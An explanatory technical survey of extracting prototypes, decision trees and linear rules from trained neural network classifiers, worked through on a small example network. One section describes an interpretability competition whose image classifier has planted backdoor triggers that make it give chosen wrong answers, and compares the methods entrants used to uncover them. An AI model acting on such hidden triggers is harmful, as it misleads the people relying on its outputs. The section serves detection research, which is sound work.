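Such tampering is probably rare, but it shows that a prototype can be correct about a network's response to a synthetic input without being a reliable guide to how it classifies real photographs. The altered network does give the doughnut picture a high score for "feather", but a rule that associates feathers with doughnuts would be wrong about nearly every photograph the network will classify.

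Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies without any tampering. If we know only a function's highest and lowest values and where they occur, no method can guarantee predicting its other values with an error below half the function's range. This is true for general neural networks and even for functions built from straight-line pieces. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest values already guarantees an error of at most half the range.

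A second small network makes this concrete:

s = 40 × max(0, x1 + x2 - 1.8) - 2

The second network, like the original example network, has its highest score, 6, at (1, 1) and its lowest, -2, at points such as (0.3, 0.3). However, the original assigns 47% of the input square to class 1, and the second network assigns only about 1%. The most confident prototypes don't reveal this difference, but boundary points do, because they lie on x1 + x2 = 1.85 in the second network and much closer to the middle of the square in the original.

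### The reply of Tagade and Rumbelow

Tagade and Rumbelow designed their prototypes partly to answer the objection about internal paths. They tested them on two photograph classifiers, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, using 11 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and 100 real images of each. For each class, they averaged the images' activations in every layer and measured how close the prototype's activations came to this average. For comparison, they also measured how close the activations of individual real images came to it.

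In 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223, the prototypes were closer to the average than individual images of the same class were. The comparison also used the rank correlation of Geirhos and colleagues. The table gives its mean over all layers, before any rescaling.

| Correlation with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Real image of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
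| Real image of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three classes (mosquito net, Alaskan malamute and flute), the new prototypes scored between 0.53 and 0.61 on ResNet-18, while the method of Olah and colleagues scored between 0.22 and 0.33. The choice of search method therefore makes a large difference, and unnatural internal activity is not inevitable. The evidence is weaker for Tagade and Rumbelow's stricter condition, that a prototype must correlate with the average at least as well as any single real image does. Only 38 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 met it. They had also tuned the search for this correlation, although they did so on the goldfish class, which was not among the 11 test classes.

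A larger difficulty is that an input can be close to the class average without being typical of the class. In the example network, the two groups of class 1 examples produce hidden activations of about (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), which average (0.2, 0.2). The input (0.7, 0.7) produces exactly this average and the same score as the real examples, 1.2, so it does better on the test than any real member of the class, even though every real member has one high value and one low value. A class of images can have the same structure, for example if some show a face and others show only an object.

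A prototype would be better evidence if it helped predict the network's mistakes on new images. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this with two classes. The prototype for "academic gown" contained a prominent light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. With 50 images of each group, accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. A gap this size could easily arise by chance in samples this small.

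The face was also much weaker in the prototype for "mortarboard", the square academic cap, which led to the prediction that adding a face would make the network mistake mortarboards for gowns. Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This result is useful because it came from looking at the prototypes rather than searching a test set for errors. But two chosen examples do not show how often such predictions succeed.

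Tagade and Rumbelow accept that they have no formal guarantee, but point out that a test set has a similar weakness, because two models can give the same outputs on every test example and differ on a later input. This is a fair reply to the demand for a guarantee. It supports using prototypes alongside test data, as they recommend, but gives no reason to rely on prototypes for inputs that nobody has checked.

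### Finding planted triggers

A 2024 competition tested prototypes against known answers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that classifies photographs and has 16 planted triggers, which are features that make it give a wrong answer chosen in advance. For instance, a spoon in any photograph could make the network answer "lawn mower". The organisers kept four of the triggers secret and asked entrants to identify them by any means.

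| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make patches that cause the error | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how strongly they affect the class | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype generation | Searches pixels directly | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Searches for a patch, then refines it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Looks for natural images that cause the error | 1 of 4 |

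Tagade and Rumbelow correctly identified the spoon, carrot and chair, but guessed a Christmas tree when the answer was a potted plant. This is a success at finding behaviour the entrants did not know in advance. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods. Both entries that found all four also used a comparison between the altered network and a normal one, which an investigator may not have.

Tagade and Rumbelow also had to change the original procedure for the entry, because maximising the raw class score tended to bring out the class's strong natural features and hide the trigger. They replaced that score with an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, and added a term that rewards variety. The natural features still remained prominent, and Tagade and Rumbelow warn that the method may be hard to use for finding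 triggers at scale. A prototype that looks like a typical member of the class can therefore miss a rare but important reason for the network's decision.

In the other part of the competition, 100 people saw each method's images or captions for the 12 known triggers and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. RFLA-Gen2 beat the previous record of 49%. Triggers that were visual styles, such as wood grain, remained difficult for all methods.

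### Keeping the search near real data

One way to get more typical prototypes is to reward inputs that are common in the data. Montavon and colleagues describe this objective:

maximise log p(class | x) + log p(x)

The first term comes from the classifier, and the second from a density model, which estimates how common an input x is. By Bayes' rule, the best x is the most likely input among members of the class, provided both models are accurate.

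For the example network, suppose the density model places a round Gaussian peak with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of the three groups of real examples. Moving from (0.9, 0.2) to (1, 1) raises the first term by 0.26 but lowers the second by about 32. The search now stops near (0.92, 0.2), among real members of the class. But this point is only 0.02 from the centre of the density model's peak, so the density model determines the prototype almost entirely, with little influence from the classifier.

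Montavon and colleagues warn that a density model fitted too closely to its data can hide the classifier's failures. They recommend a looser model for checking a classifier, such as one that only favours natural colours. But when the goal is to learn about a class that the network already predicts correctly, they advise against making the model too loose, because the prototype may end up far from the data.

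A trained image generator raises the same problem, as Olah and colleagues warned. A simple check is to repeat the search with a different classifier. If the images barely change, most of their detail probably comes from the generator.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids trained generators for this reason and uses real images of the class as a reference. Its search matches the distribution of the new image's internal activations to that of the real images. In each channel of a layer, it sorts both sets of activations and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. Sorting ignores where in the image a feature appears, but matching the sorted values discourages a pattern from repeating more often than it does in real images.

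ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of the resulting images, compared with 29.4% for magnitude-constrained optimisation. CLIP, which had no part in the search, recognised the intended class in 66.6% of them, close to the 69.1% it achieved on real photographs. A study with 58 people also favoured the new method. The images are therefore recognisable, but their realism comes partly from the reference images. The search now looks for activity like that of real examples instead of any input the network would assign to the class, so it would probably miss most fooling images.

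Fort and Whitaker make their layered images without reference images or a trained generator. Their method assumes only that detail is spread in a certain way across coarse and fine scales, so the scene's content has to come mainly from CLIP. This makes it easier to tell what the search added, although they also used extra text prompts to suppress written words and improve the rendering.

Starting the search from a real example is even simpler. In the example network, a gradient search from (0.9, 0.2) stops at (1, 0.2), which still resembles the first group. The experimenter can keep the result closer to the starting point by penalizing distance from it. But Montavon and colleagues note that as the penalty grows, the prototype converges to the starting point and carries no new information.

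Another option is to change the network. Hein and colleagues mix noise images into the training data and penalise confident answers on them. In a stronger version, each training step first searches near the noise image for the input the network classifies most confidently, then lowers the confidence there. *TIE* instead adds a "garbage" class and, after each pass through the training data, fills it with generated images on which the network is unusually uncertain. The images generated for the ordinary classes gradually became recognisable. A digit classifier trained this way put 89.5% of clothing images in the garbage class, compared with 23.4% when the garbage class held only fixed noise. But rejecting another dataset is easier than withstanding a new search for inputs that fool the network, and Nguyen and colleagues' retrained digit classifiers did not withstand one. Prototypes extracted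 after retraining also describe the retrained network, not the original.

If the network must stay as it is, the experimenter can discard implausible points after the search. The filter could measure each point's distance from the nearest real example, use a density model, or compare the point's internal activations with those of real examples. It cannot rely on the network's confidence, which is also high for fooling images. In the example network, discarding every point more than 0.2 from the centre of the nearest real group would remove (1, 1), which is about 0.81 away.

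With that filter, a confidence threshold of 0.95 leaves no prototypes of class 1, so the experimenter has to lower the threshold to 0.85 or less. The filter also removes evidence of how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which matters if the network will receive such inputs in use. Storing the rejected points separately is therefore safer than deleting them, especially since including them can change the measured fidelity of the rules.

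## Decision trees and if-then rules learned from the found points

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as "is x1 above 0.75?". Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which assigns a class. To turn the tree into rules, a program follows each path from the top to a leaf and joins the tests along it with "and". A tree learner chooses the tests using only the labelled points it receives, so the rules depend heavily on which points the search found.

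### How a tree learner picks a split

Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, describes the usual procedure for building a decision tree. The learner lists every way to split the points with a single test, scores each split and applies the best one. It then repeats this on each resulting group until every group contains only one class. For a numeric input, the learner commonly considers thresholds midway between neighbouring values, so the values 10, 14, 20 and 30 give thresholds of 12, 17 and 25.

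ID3, a widely used tree learner, and its successor C4.5 score splits using entropy, which measures how mixed a group of points is:

entropy = -Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of points in each class. Entropy is 0 if all the points belong to one class and 1 bit if two classes are equally common. Information gain is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, weighted by their size. Information gain favours tests with many outcomes. A test on a customer's account number, for instance, would put every customer in a separate group with zero entropy. C4.5 therefore uses the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes.

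Suppose bisection on the example network has produced two pairs of points that straddle the boundary. The points (0.74, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.74) are in class 0, and (0.76, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.76) are in class 1. The entropy of the four labels is 1 bit. A split at x1 = 0.75 isolates (0.76, 0.30) and leaves a group of three with an entropy of 0.918. The weighted average entropy after the split is 0.689, so the gain is 0.311 and the gain ratio is 0.384. The only other threshold for x1 is 0.52, which leaves an even mix on both sides and has zero gain. The figures for x2 are the same, so the learner has to break the tie between the two splits.

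If it chooses x1, a split at x2 = 0.75 then separates the remaining three points perfectly. The finished tree gives three rules:

- If x1 > 0.75, class 1.
- If x1 ≤ 0.75 and x2 > 0.75, class 1.
- If x1 ≤ 0.75 and x2 ≤ 0.75, class 0.

Together they are equivalent to the earlier rule "class 1 if x1 > 0.75 or x2 > 0.75, otherwise class 0", which gives the same class as the network on about 97% of the input square.

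### Trees from evolved prototypes

Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, learned trees from prototypes instead of boundary points. Their method has three steps:

1. A genetic algorithm queries the trained network to find prototypes. According to *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), it does this for each class and uses the input data to constrain the prototypes.
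2. A selection mechanism keeps a subset of the prototypes.
3. A standard tree learner, such as ID3 or C5.0 (the successor to C4.5), fits a tree to that subset.

Krishnan and colleagues report that the method can extract different trees from a trained network that are highly accurate and easy to understand. According to the survey, the trees are also smaller and need less data. These results don't show that the trees describe the network well. Accuracy measures agreement with the true labels rather than with the network's predictions (fidelity), and a tree fitted to a few widely separated prototypes will be small however complicated the network is.

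Suppose, for instance, that the search on the example network returns (0.2, 0.2) for class 0 and (1, 1) for class 1. A single split on either x1 or x2 separates them. If the learner picks x1, the rule is "class 1 if x1 > 0.6", which agrees with the network on only about 76% of the square. The rule leaves out x2, although x2 matters as much as x1.

The threshold of 0.6 is the midpoint between the two prototypes. If the search had returned (0.44, 0.44), an equally good prototype for class 0, the threshold would have been 0.72 and the agreement about 78%. The other small network, with the score 40 × max(0, x1 + x2 - 1.8) - 2, gives (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1) the same scores as the example network does. These prototypes therefore give the same rule for both networks, but the rule agrees with the other network on only about 61% of the square.

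Collecting more prototypes doesn't solve the problem. With confidence thresholds of 0.85 for class 0 and 0.95 for class 1, every class 0 prototype in the example network has an x1 below about 0.53, and every class 1 prototype has an x1 above about 0.62. A single split between these values classifies thousands of prototypes perfectly, so the learner stops there. The resulting tree agrees with the network 73% to 76% of the time.

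Constraining the prototypes with real data can help. Suppose the real examples again form groups near (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.3), and the constrained search returns (0.92, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.92) for class 1 and (0.3, 0.3) for class 0. The rule "class 1 if x1 > 0.61 or x2 > 0.61" fits all three prototypes and agrees with the network on 84% of the square. The rule "class 0 if x1 is between 0.25 and 0.61, otherwise class 1" also fits them with the same number of splits, but it agrees with the network on only 64% of the square. A learner that breaks ties in favour of x1 would return the second rule.

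The selection step also matters because a genetic search often returns many near-copies of one point. Entropy depends on the number of points in each class, so fifty near-copies of a prototype count as fifty points. Removing them stops one crowded area from dominating the choice of splits. Keeping a different subset can also change the tree, so both the selection and the random seed are worth varying.

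Dancey notes that experimenters normally divide numeric inputs into ranges before using the original ID3 algorithm. This fixes the possible thresholds in advance. If the only cut is at 0.5, no choice of points can produce a rule with a threshold of 0.75.

Some methods combine typical points with points near the boundary. The 2018 survey describes one for support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on a few training examples called support vectors. The method finds a prototype for each class by clustering, uses the prototypes and support vectors to define ellipsoids, and converts the ellipsoids into if-then rules. Because it needs the support vectors, it can't treat the classifier as a black box.

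### New queries at every node

Boundary pairs place thresholds more accurately than prototypes do, but a tree learner can still choose poor splits when it has only a few pairs. Suppose we add a pair across the diagonal, (0.61, 0.61) in class 0 and (0.64, 0.64) in class 1, to the four boundary points above. A learner that uses the gain ratio still splits first at x1 = 0.75 and x2 = 0.75. It then splits at x1 = 0.625, which leaves one point of each class, (0.64, 0.64) and (0.74, 0.30), in the same group.

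Two splits separate these points equally well. Splitting at x2 = 0.47 raises the tree's agreement with the network to 98.1%, but splitting at x1 = 0.69 lowers it to 94.0%, because that split assigns a whole vertical strip to class 1, including inputs with a very low x2. An extra pair of correctly labelled points can therefore make the rules worse.

Ordinary tree learners have fewer points at each successive level of the tree, so they often choose the lower splits badly. TREPAN, Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, addresses this by using the network to label additional points at each node, where the tree might split. In its published experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 points before each split and generated new ones if the training data supplied too few.

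TREPAN draws each new point at random from a model of the training data, with the constraint that the point must satisfy all the tests on the path to the node. It models a categorical feature by counting how often each value occurs, and a numeric feature by adding up small bell curves centred on the observed values. It doesn't search for inputs on which the network is especially confident or undecided.

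In the disputed group above, x1 lies between 0.625 and 0.75 and x2 is at most 0.75. A thousand points spread over this area would show that the class depends mostly on x2. The learner would then split at an x2 value slightly above 0.5, and the bad split at x1 = 0.69 would no longer tie for best.

TREPAN also chooses which node to expand next by estimating where the tree could gain the most fidelity:

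priority = share of inputs that reach the node × (1 - fidelity at the node)

A node that receives 20% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them has a priority of 0.02. A node that receives 2% of inputs and agrees on 60% has a priority of 0.008, so the algorithm expands it later. A node becomes a leaf when further queries show, with high probability, that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. The experimenter can also limit the size of the tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 tests.

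Each test in a TREPAN tree can be an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. For example, the single test "at least 1 of (x1 > 0.75, x2 > 0.75)" replaces two tests in the ordinary tree above. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds more as long as they improve the gain ratio.

Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with C4.5 trees learned directly from the training data. In the table, each C4.5 test has one condition, while a TREPAN test may have several.

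| Task | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 71.0% | 81.8% | 17.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 84.4% | 87.6% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 90.3% | 91.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 89.2% | 90.8% | 20.1 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

TREPAN was more accurate on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. Querying a network can therefore produce a more accurate tree than learning from the original data alone. The evidence that the trees are easier to understand is weaker, because Craven and Shavlik measured only the trees' size, not how well people understood them. On three of the four tasks, TREPAN's trees had fewer tests but more conditions in total. On the fourth, protein coding, its tree was much smaller by both counts and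 still agreed with the network on 92.4% of test examples.

Modelling each feature separately can produce unrealistic queries. Suppose half the real examples lie near (0.3, 0.3) and a quarter near each of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). If we draw x1 and x2 independently, about one query in sixteen will have both values near 0.9, although no real example does. TREPAN may then use part of the tree to classify inputs that never occur in practice.

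Dancey's own algorithm, ExTree, reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions at each node from only the examples that reach it. In the same data, once a test has selected inputs with a high x1, the new estimate for x2 centres on 0.2. ExTree also replaces the original class labels with the network's, which removes labelling errors.

Dancey illustrates why extra points improve a numeric threshold. If the true threshold is 0.5 and the nearest points on either side are at 0.4 and 0.8, the midpoint rule gives 0.6. New points at 0.45 and 0.6 move it to 0.525. On an artificial dataset with a sine-shaped boundary, generating more points raised the accuracy and fidelity of the extracted tree. On real datasets, ExTree's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data.

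*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* describes related work in which Johansson and colleagues used genetic programming to evolve decision trees that imitate an ensemble of neural networks. Trees based only on the original training data were the least accurate on test data, and trees that also used examples labelled by the ensemble were significantly more accurate.

Other black-box methods differ mainly in where they get their points and how they simplify the tree. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes ANN-DT, which labels artificial samples with the network and fits a binary tree to them. DecText, which resembles TREPAN, prunes its tree from the bottom up, replacing a test with a leaf if this improves fidelity (the tree's agreement with the network) on random inputs. This suits rule extraction better than ordinary pruning, which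 is meant to stop a tree from fitting errors in the data. The network's answers contain no such errors, although a tree can still overfit the particular points the search returned.

Bisection can locate a threshold to within about 0.01 with around nine queries, while TREPAN may use a thousand for a single split. But TREPAN's queries cover the whole area that a node represents, so they show how much of it a rule gets wrong. A sensible combination would use boundary pairs to suggest thresholds and random queries at each node to choose between them. With either method, a tree that tests one input at a time still needs many small steps to follow a slanted boundary, which a rule with a weighted sum of inputs can describe directly.

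### Rules for a single decision

A single tree for a whole network often cannot be both short and faithful to the network. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, by Guidotti and colleagues, introduces LORE, which avoids this tradeoff by explaining one decision at a time. LORE is based on the premise that a decision boundary may be complicated overall but is probably simple near any particular input.

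To explain the decision on an input x, LORE runs its two genetic searches, one for each class, with this fitness for a candidate z:

F = A + (1 - d) - B

Here A is 1 if z is in the run's target class and 0 otherwise. The distance d between x and z runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of categorical features that differ with a scaled distance for the numeric features. B is 1 if z is identical to x and 0 otherwise. Any new candidate in the target class scores at least 1, with closer candidates scoring higher, and any candidate outside the class scores below 1.

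The search needs only class labels, not probabilities. Each run starts with 500 copies of x and lasts ten generations, so one explanation takes about 10,000 queries. Crossover swaps the values of two features between parents, and mutation draws a new value from that feature's distribution in the data. In the run for the other class, fitness measures only closeness to x until a candidate crosses the boundary, so the first crossing depends on a lucky mutation or crossover.

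LORE combines the two groups and fits a C4.5-style tree to them. The path that x follows through the tree becomes the decision rule. Counterfactual rules describe changes that would reverse the decision. To find them, LORE counts how many conditions x fails on each path that leads to the other class, then keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions.

Guidotti and colleagues illustrate this with a model that denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The decision rule is "if age ≤ 25, job is clerk and income ≤ 900, deny". Four other paths in the tree lead to a loan.

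| Path to a loan | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age ≤ 25, clerk, income > 900 | 1 |
| Age between 17 and 25, other job | 1 |
| Age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, other job | 2 |
| Age > 25, income > 1,500 | 2 |

LORE returns the top two paths. The applicant could get the loan by earning slightly more than 900 or by having a different type of job. But counting conditions treats all changes as equally easy, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some, such as becoming younger, are impossible.

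The tests of LORE used three datasets about people: income records, criminal defendants and credit applicants. Each dataset had a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network to explain. Averaged over all datasets and models, the local tree gave the same class as the model for 96.2% of the inputs being explained. Its fidelity score was 0.993, but that measures agreement on the tree's training points, so it doesn't show how well the tree would match the model on new points nearby.

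The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. LORE turns each rule into a specific input by changing x just enough to meet the rule's conditions. The model gave these inputs the class that the rule predicted in only about 59% of cases. The figure was about 50% with the best of the simpler ways to generate neighbours, so the genetic search helps. Even so, roughly two in five of LORE's counterfactuals would mislead the person who received them.

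One possible reason is that the fitness function draws same-class candidates towards x, but nothing draws them towards the boundary. For the input (0.6, 0.3) in the example network, the same-class candidates might reach only as far as x1 = 0.68, while the nearest class 1 candidate has x1 = 0.76. The tree would then split at 0.72, and the smallest change that satisfies "x1 > 0.72" would give an input such as (0.721, 0.3), which is still in class 0. Bisection between the two nearest candidates would move the threshold to 0.75 in a few more queries. At the very least, a program should query the model on each counterfactual before showing it to anyone.

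Such a check is particularly important when a rule involves a sensitive feature. In one example from the data on defendants, the rule for "high risk" includes being African-American, and one counterfactual changes only the person's race. The rule comes from the local tree, so the experimenter has to make the same change in the model's input to see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, this is more direct evidence about the effect of race than a flip point in which six features change at once.

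Guidotti and colleagues also compared LORE with LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a linear model to random inputs near the one being explained. LORE reproduced the random forests' decisions more often than LIME on all three datasets. For neural networks, LORE did better only on the data about defendants, where it matched 98.7% of decisions against 90.2% for LIME. LIME did better on the credit data (100% against 98.0%) and the income data (99.8% against 91.8%). The general claim that LORE outperforms LIME is therefore too strong for neural networks, at least on this measure.

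Because the search is random, LORE can return different rules for the same decision, so someone who asks twice why a model rejected a loan may get two different lists of reasons. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on each input and measured how much the sets of features in the rules overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. For neural networks, the average overlap was between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. Anchor, a method that adds conditions to a rule until it is precise enough, was less stable, scoring between 0.53 and 0.79.

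### A shallow tree for each pair of prototypes

Local trees can also be combined to cover the whole input space. Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, divide a two-class problem into regions and fit a small tree to each. Their prototypes are cluster centres computed from real data rather than inputs found by searching a network. The method works as follows:

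1. Cluster the examples of each class separately and use the cluster centres as prototypes. The main experiments used ten per class.
2. For each training example, find the nearest prototype of each class. Examples with the same pair of nearest prototypes form a region.
3. Remove regions that have too few examples or are too unbalanced between the classes, and move their examples to the remaining regions.
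4. Fit a shallow decision tree to the examples in each region.

The two prototypes in a pair belong to different classes, so part of the boundary should run between them, and a short tree may be enough to describe it. To classify a new input, the program finds the pair with the smallest total squared distance to the input and applies that pair's tree.

Blachnik and colleagues compared the method with ordinary decision trees of similar accuracy on six datasets. The ordinary trees needed between 185 and 882 rules in total, while the method needed an average of between 7 and 26 rules per region. Blachnik and colleagues emphasise this difference, but the method's total is approximately its average multiplied by the number of regions.

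| Dataset | Ordinary tree: accuracy | Paired prototypes: accuracy | Ordinary tree: rules | Paired prototypes: rules per region | Regions | Paired prototypes: total rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codrna | 95.5% | 95.1% | 882 | 15.2 | 33 | 501 |
| Electricity | 83.8% | 83.7% | 550 | 26.2 | 25 | 655 |
| Covtype | 81.3% | 81.2% | 691 | 26.8 | 12 | 322 |
| Banana | 88.8% | 88.8% | 237 | 7.3 | 6 | 44 |
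| Ring | 85.1% | 84.3% | 185 | 23.7 | 14 | 332 |
| Twonorm | 84.6% | 83.3% | 344 | 25.7 | 10 | 257 |

The total is lower on four datasets but higher on electricity and ring. The method is still useful to someone who wants to understand one prediction, because the individual rules are shorter. Its trees are three to six levels deep, compared with nine or ten for the ordinary trees. However, the reader also has to know which region the input belongs to, and that depends on its distances to prototypes across all the features. With 54 features, as in covtype, this part of the explanation is complicated.

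These experiments used the classes recorded in the datasets, so the rules explain the data and not any trained network. The same procedure could explain a network if its answers replaced the recorded classes and prototypes found by search replaced the cluster centres. In the example network, the prototype (0.3, 0.3) forms one pair with (0.92, 0.2) and another with (0.2, 0.92), and the two pairs' regions meet along the line x1 = x2. With enough labelled points in each region, the best single split is x1 = 0.75 where x1 is larger than x2, and x2 = 0.75 where x2 is larger. These splits give the same rules as the four boundary points did, with the same agreement of about 97%. The prototypes alone would have put both thresholds at 0.61, so the improvement comes from the additional points that the network labels between them.

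## Linear-inequality rules from the slope at boundary points

A linear-inequality rule compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. One such condition, x1 + x2 > 1.25, describes the diagonal piece of the example network's boundary. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, which is a line for two inputs, a plane for three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. HYPINV, Saad and Wunsch's inversion-based algorithm, derives such hyperplanes from boundary points and the network's slope at each one.

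### The tangent rule

Suppose b is a boundary point of a two-class network, so its score s(b) is 0. Close to b, the score is approximately a straight-line function of the input:

s(x) ≈ s(b) + ∇s(b)·(x - b)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. Since s(b) is 0 and the network chooses class 1 when the score is positive, this gives the tangent rule:

class 1 if ∇s(b)·(x - b) > 0

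The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so the rule's hyperplane is tangent to the boundary at b.

Fan and colleagues describe HYPINV as using the sign of an inner product (the dot above) between an input and a tangent vector. The calculation also needs the position of b. At b = (0.75, 0.2) in the example network, the gradient is (8, 0). Its inner product with the class 0 input (0.6, 0.3) is 4.8, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting b from the input first gives 8 × (0.6 - 0.75) = -1.2, which has the right sign.

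The gradient of the probability works equally well, because on the boundary it is a quarter of the score's gradient. With more than two classes, each rule separates only the two classes whose scores are equal at b.

Keeping the term s(b) helps when the search stops slightly off the boundary. At (0.76, 0.2), for example, the score is 0.08. Ignoring it gives the rule x1 > 0.76, while including it gives 0.08 + 8(x1 - 0.76) > 0, which simplifies to the correct rule, x1 > 0.75.

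Genetic search and bisection find boundary points without a gradient. The program can then estimate the slopes from nearby scores or, if it has only class labels, fit a hyperplane through several boundary points. The fit requires at least as many points as there are inputs, all on the same flat piece of the boundary. For example, the points (0.75, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.75) lie on different pieces, and the line through them, x1 + x2 = 0.95, meets the boundary only at those two points.

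### Adding hyperplanes where the rules fail

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, summarise HYPINV as moving a training point along gradients to the boundary and using the result to approximate the boundary with hyperplanes. According to Hailesilassie, the finished rules join hyperplanes with "and" and "or". Repeating the search wherever the rules are wrong gives the following procedure:

1. Start with a simple rule, such as "always class 0".
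2. Find an input on which the rules and the network disagree.
3. Move it to the boundary by gradient or evolutionary search.
4. Calculate the gradient there and write down the tangent rule.
5. Combine the new inequality with the existing ones.
6. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs, and return to step 2 if it is too low.

The table follows this procedure on the example network, using the linearised step for the search. Each new inequality joins the others with "or".

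| Disagreement | Boundary point | Gradient | Inequality for class 1 | Fidelity | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | | none | 53.1% | 1.00 bits |
| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.75, 0.2) | (8, 0) | x1 > 0.75 | 78.1% | 0.65 bits |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.75) | (0, 8) | x2 > 0.75 | 96.9% | 0.17 bits |
| (0.7, 0.7) | (0.625, 0.625) | (8, 8) | x1 + x2 > 1.25 | 100% | 0 bits |

Rules built from three boundary points reproduce every decision of the network. The last disagreement is the hardest to find, because after two inequalities the rules are wrong on only one input in 32.

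Saad and Wunsch also analyse rule extraction in terms of information theory. The last column illustrates one way to do this, giving the entropy of the network's decision for an input drawn uniformly from the square, once we know which of the inequalities so far the input satisfies. At the start the two decisions are almost equally likely, and knowing which of the three inequalities the input satisfies removes all the uncertainty.

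Saad and Wunsch tested HYPINV on synthetic problems and a real aerospace problem, and compared it with similar algorithms on benchmarks. They knew of no other black-box method that extracted hyperplane rules from networks with continuous or binary inputs. *Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, a Texas Tech University dissertation, develops the same approach and compares it with a causality index, which gives a preliminary explanation of a network.

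### Arbitrary fidelity and curved boundaries

Saad and Wunsch say HYPINV can generate rules with any desired fidelity, though higher fidelity requires more complex rules. For a ReLU network, even perfect fidelity is possible in principle. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that when finitely many linear regions cover the inputs, the boundary between two classes consists of finitely many flat pieces. The example network has only three pieces, but a larger network may have far too many to list.

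The S-shaped units common in older networks produce curved boundaries, which no finite set of hyperplanes matches exactly. Suppose a network assigns class 0 to the inputs within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5) and class 1 to the rest of the square. The boundary is a circle, and the tangents at evenly spaced points on it form a polygon around it. The rules wrongly assign class 0 to the gaps between the circle and the polygon's corners.

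| Tangent lines | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 97.2% |
| 16 | 99.3% |
| 32 | 99.8% |

With two inputs, doubling the number of lines cuts the error to about a quarter, so any fidelity below 100% can be reached with enough lines. The number of hyperplanes needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. For a smooth, rounded region with ten inputs, cutting a small error to a quarter takes about 512 times as many hyperplanes.

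*A Geometrical Approach to Constructing Neural Networks for Perfect Training-set Classification* (2026) separates the MNIST training images of handwritten digits without error using 278, 356 or 625 hyperplanes, depending on how they are chosen. These counts are only a rough guide to how many a rule extractor would need, because the hyperplanes separate the images by their recorded labels rather than by a network's decisions. Each hyperplane has one weight per pixel, so even the smallest set has about 218,000 weights.

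### Combining the inequalities

"Or" works for class 1 in the example because class 0 is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. All class 0 inputs lie on the same side of each of the three hyperplanes, so class 0 is the region where x1 ≤ 0.75 *and* x2 ≤ 0.75 *and* x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25. Class 1 isn't convex, because (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) belong to it but their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), doesn't. Joining the three class 1 inequalities with "and" would cover only the upper-right corner of the square and reduce fidelity to 59.4%.

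Some networks need both words. Suppose a network chooses class 1 when exactly one of its two inputs exceeds 0.5. At (0.5, 0.2) the tangent rule is "class 1 if x1 > 0.5", but at (0.5, 0.8) it is "class 1 if x1 < 0.5". Both are correct near their own boundary points and wrong elsewhere. A correct description has to limit each one to part of the square:

class 1 if (x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5) or (x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5)

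One general solution is to record which side of every hyperplane an input falls on and query the network in each resulting cell. The three lines in the example divide the square into seven cells, only one of which belongs to class 0. But with ten inputs, 20 hyperplanes can create 616,666 cells. Most would contain no real data, and any cell that the true boundary crosses would still contain both classes.

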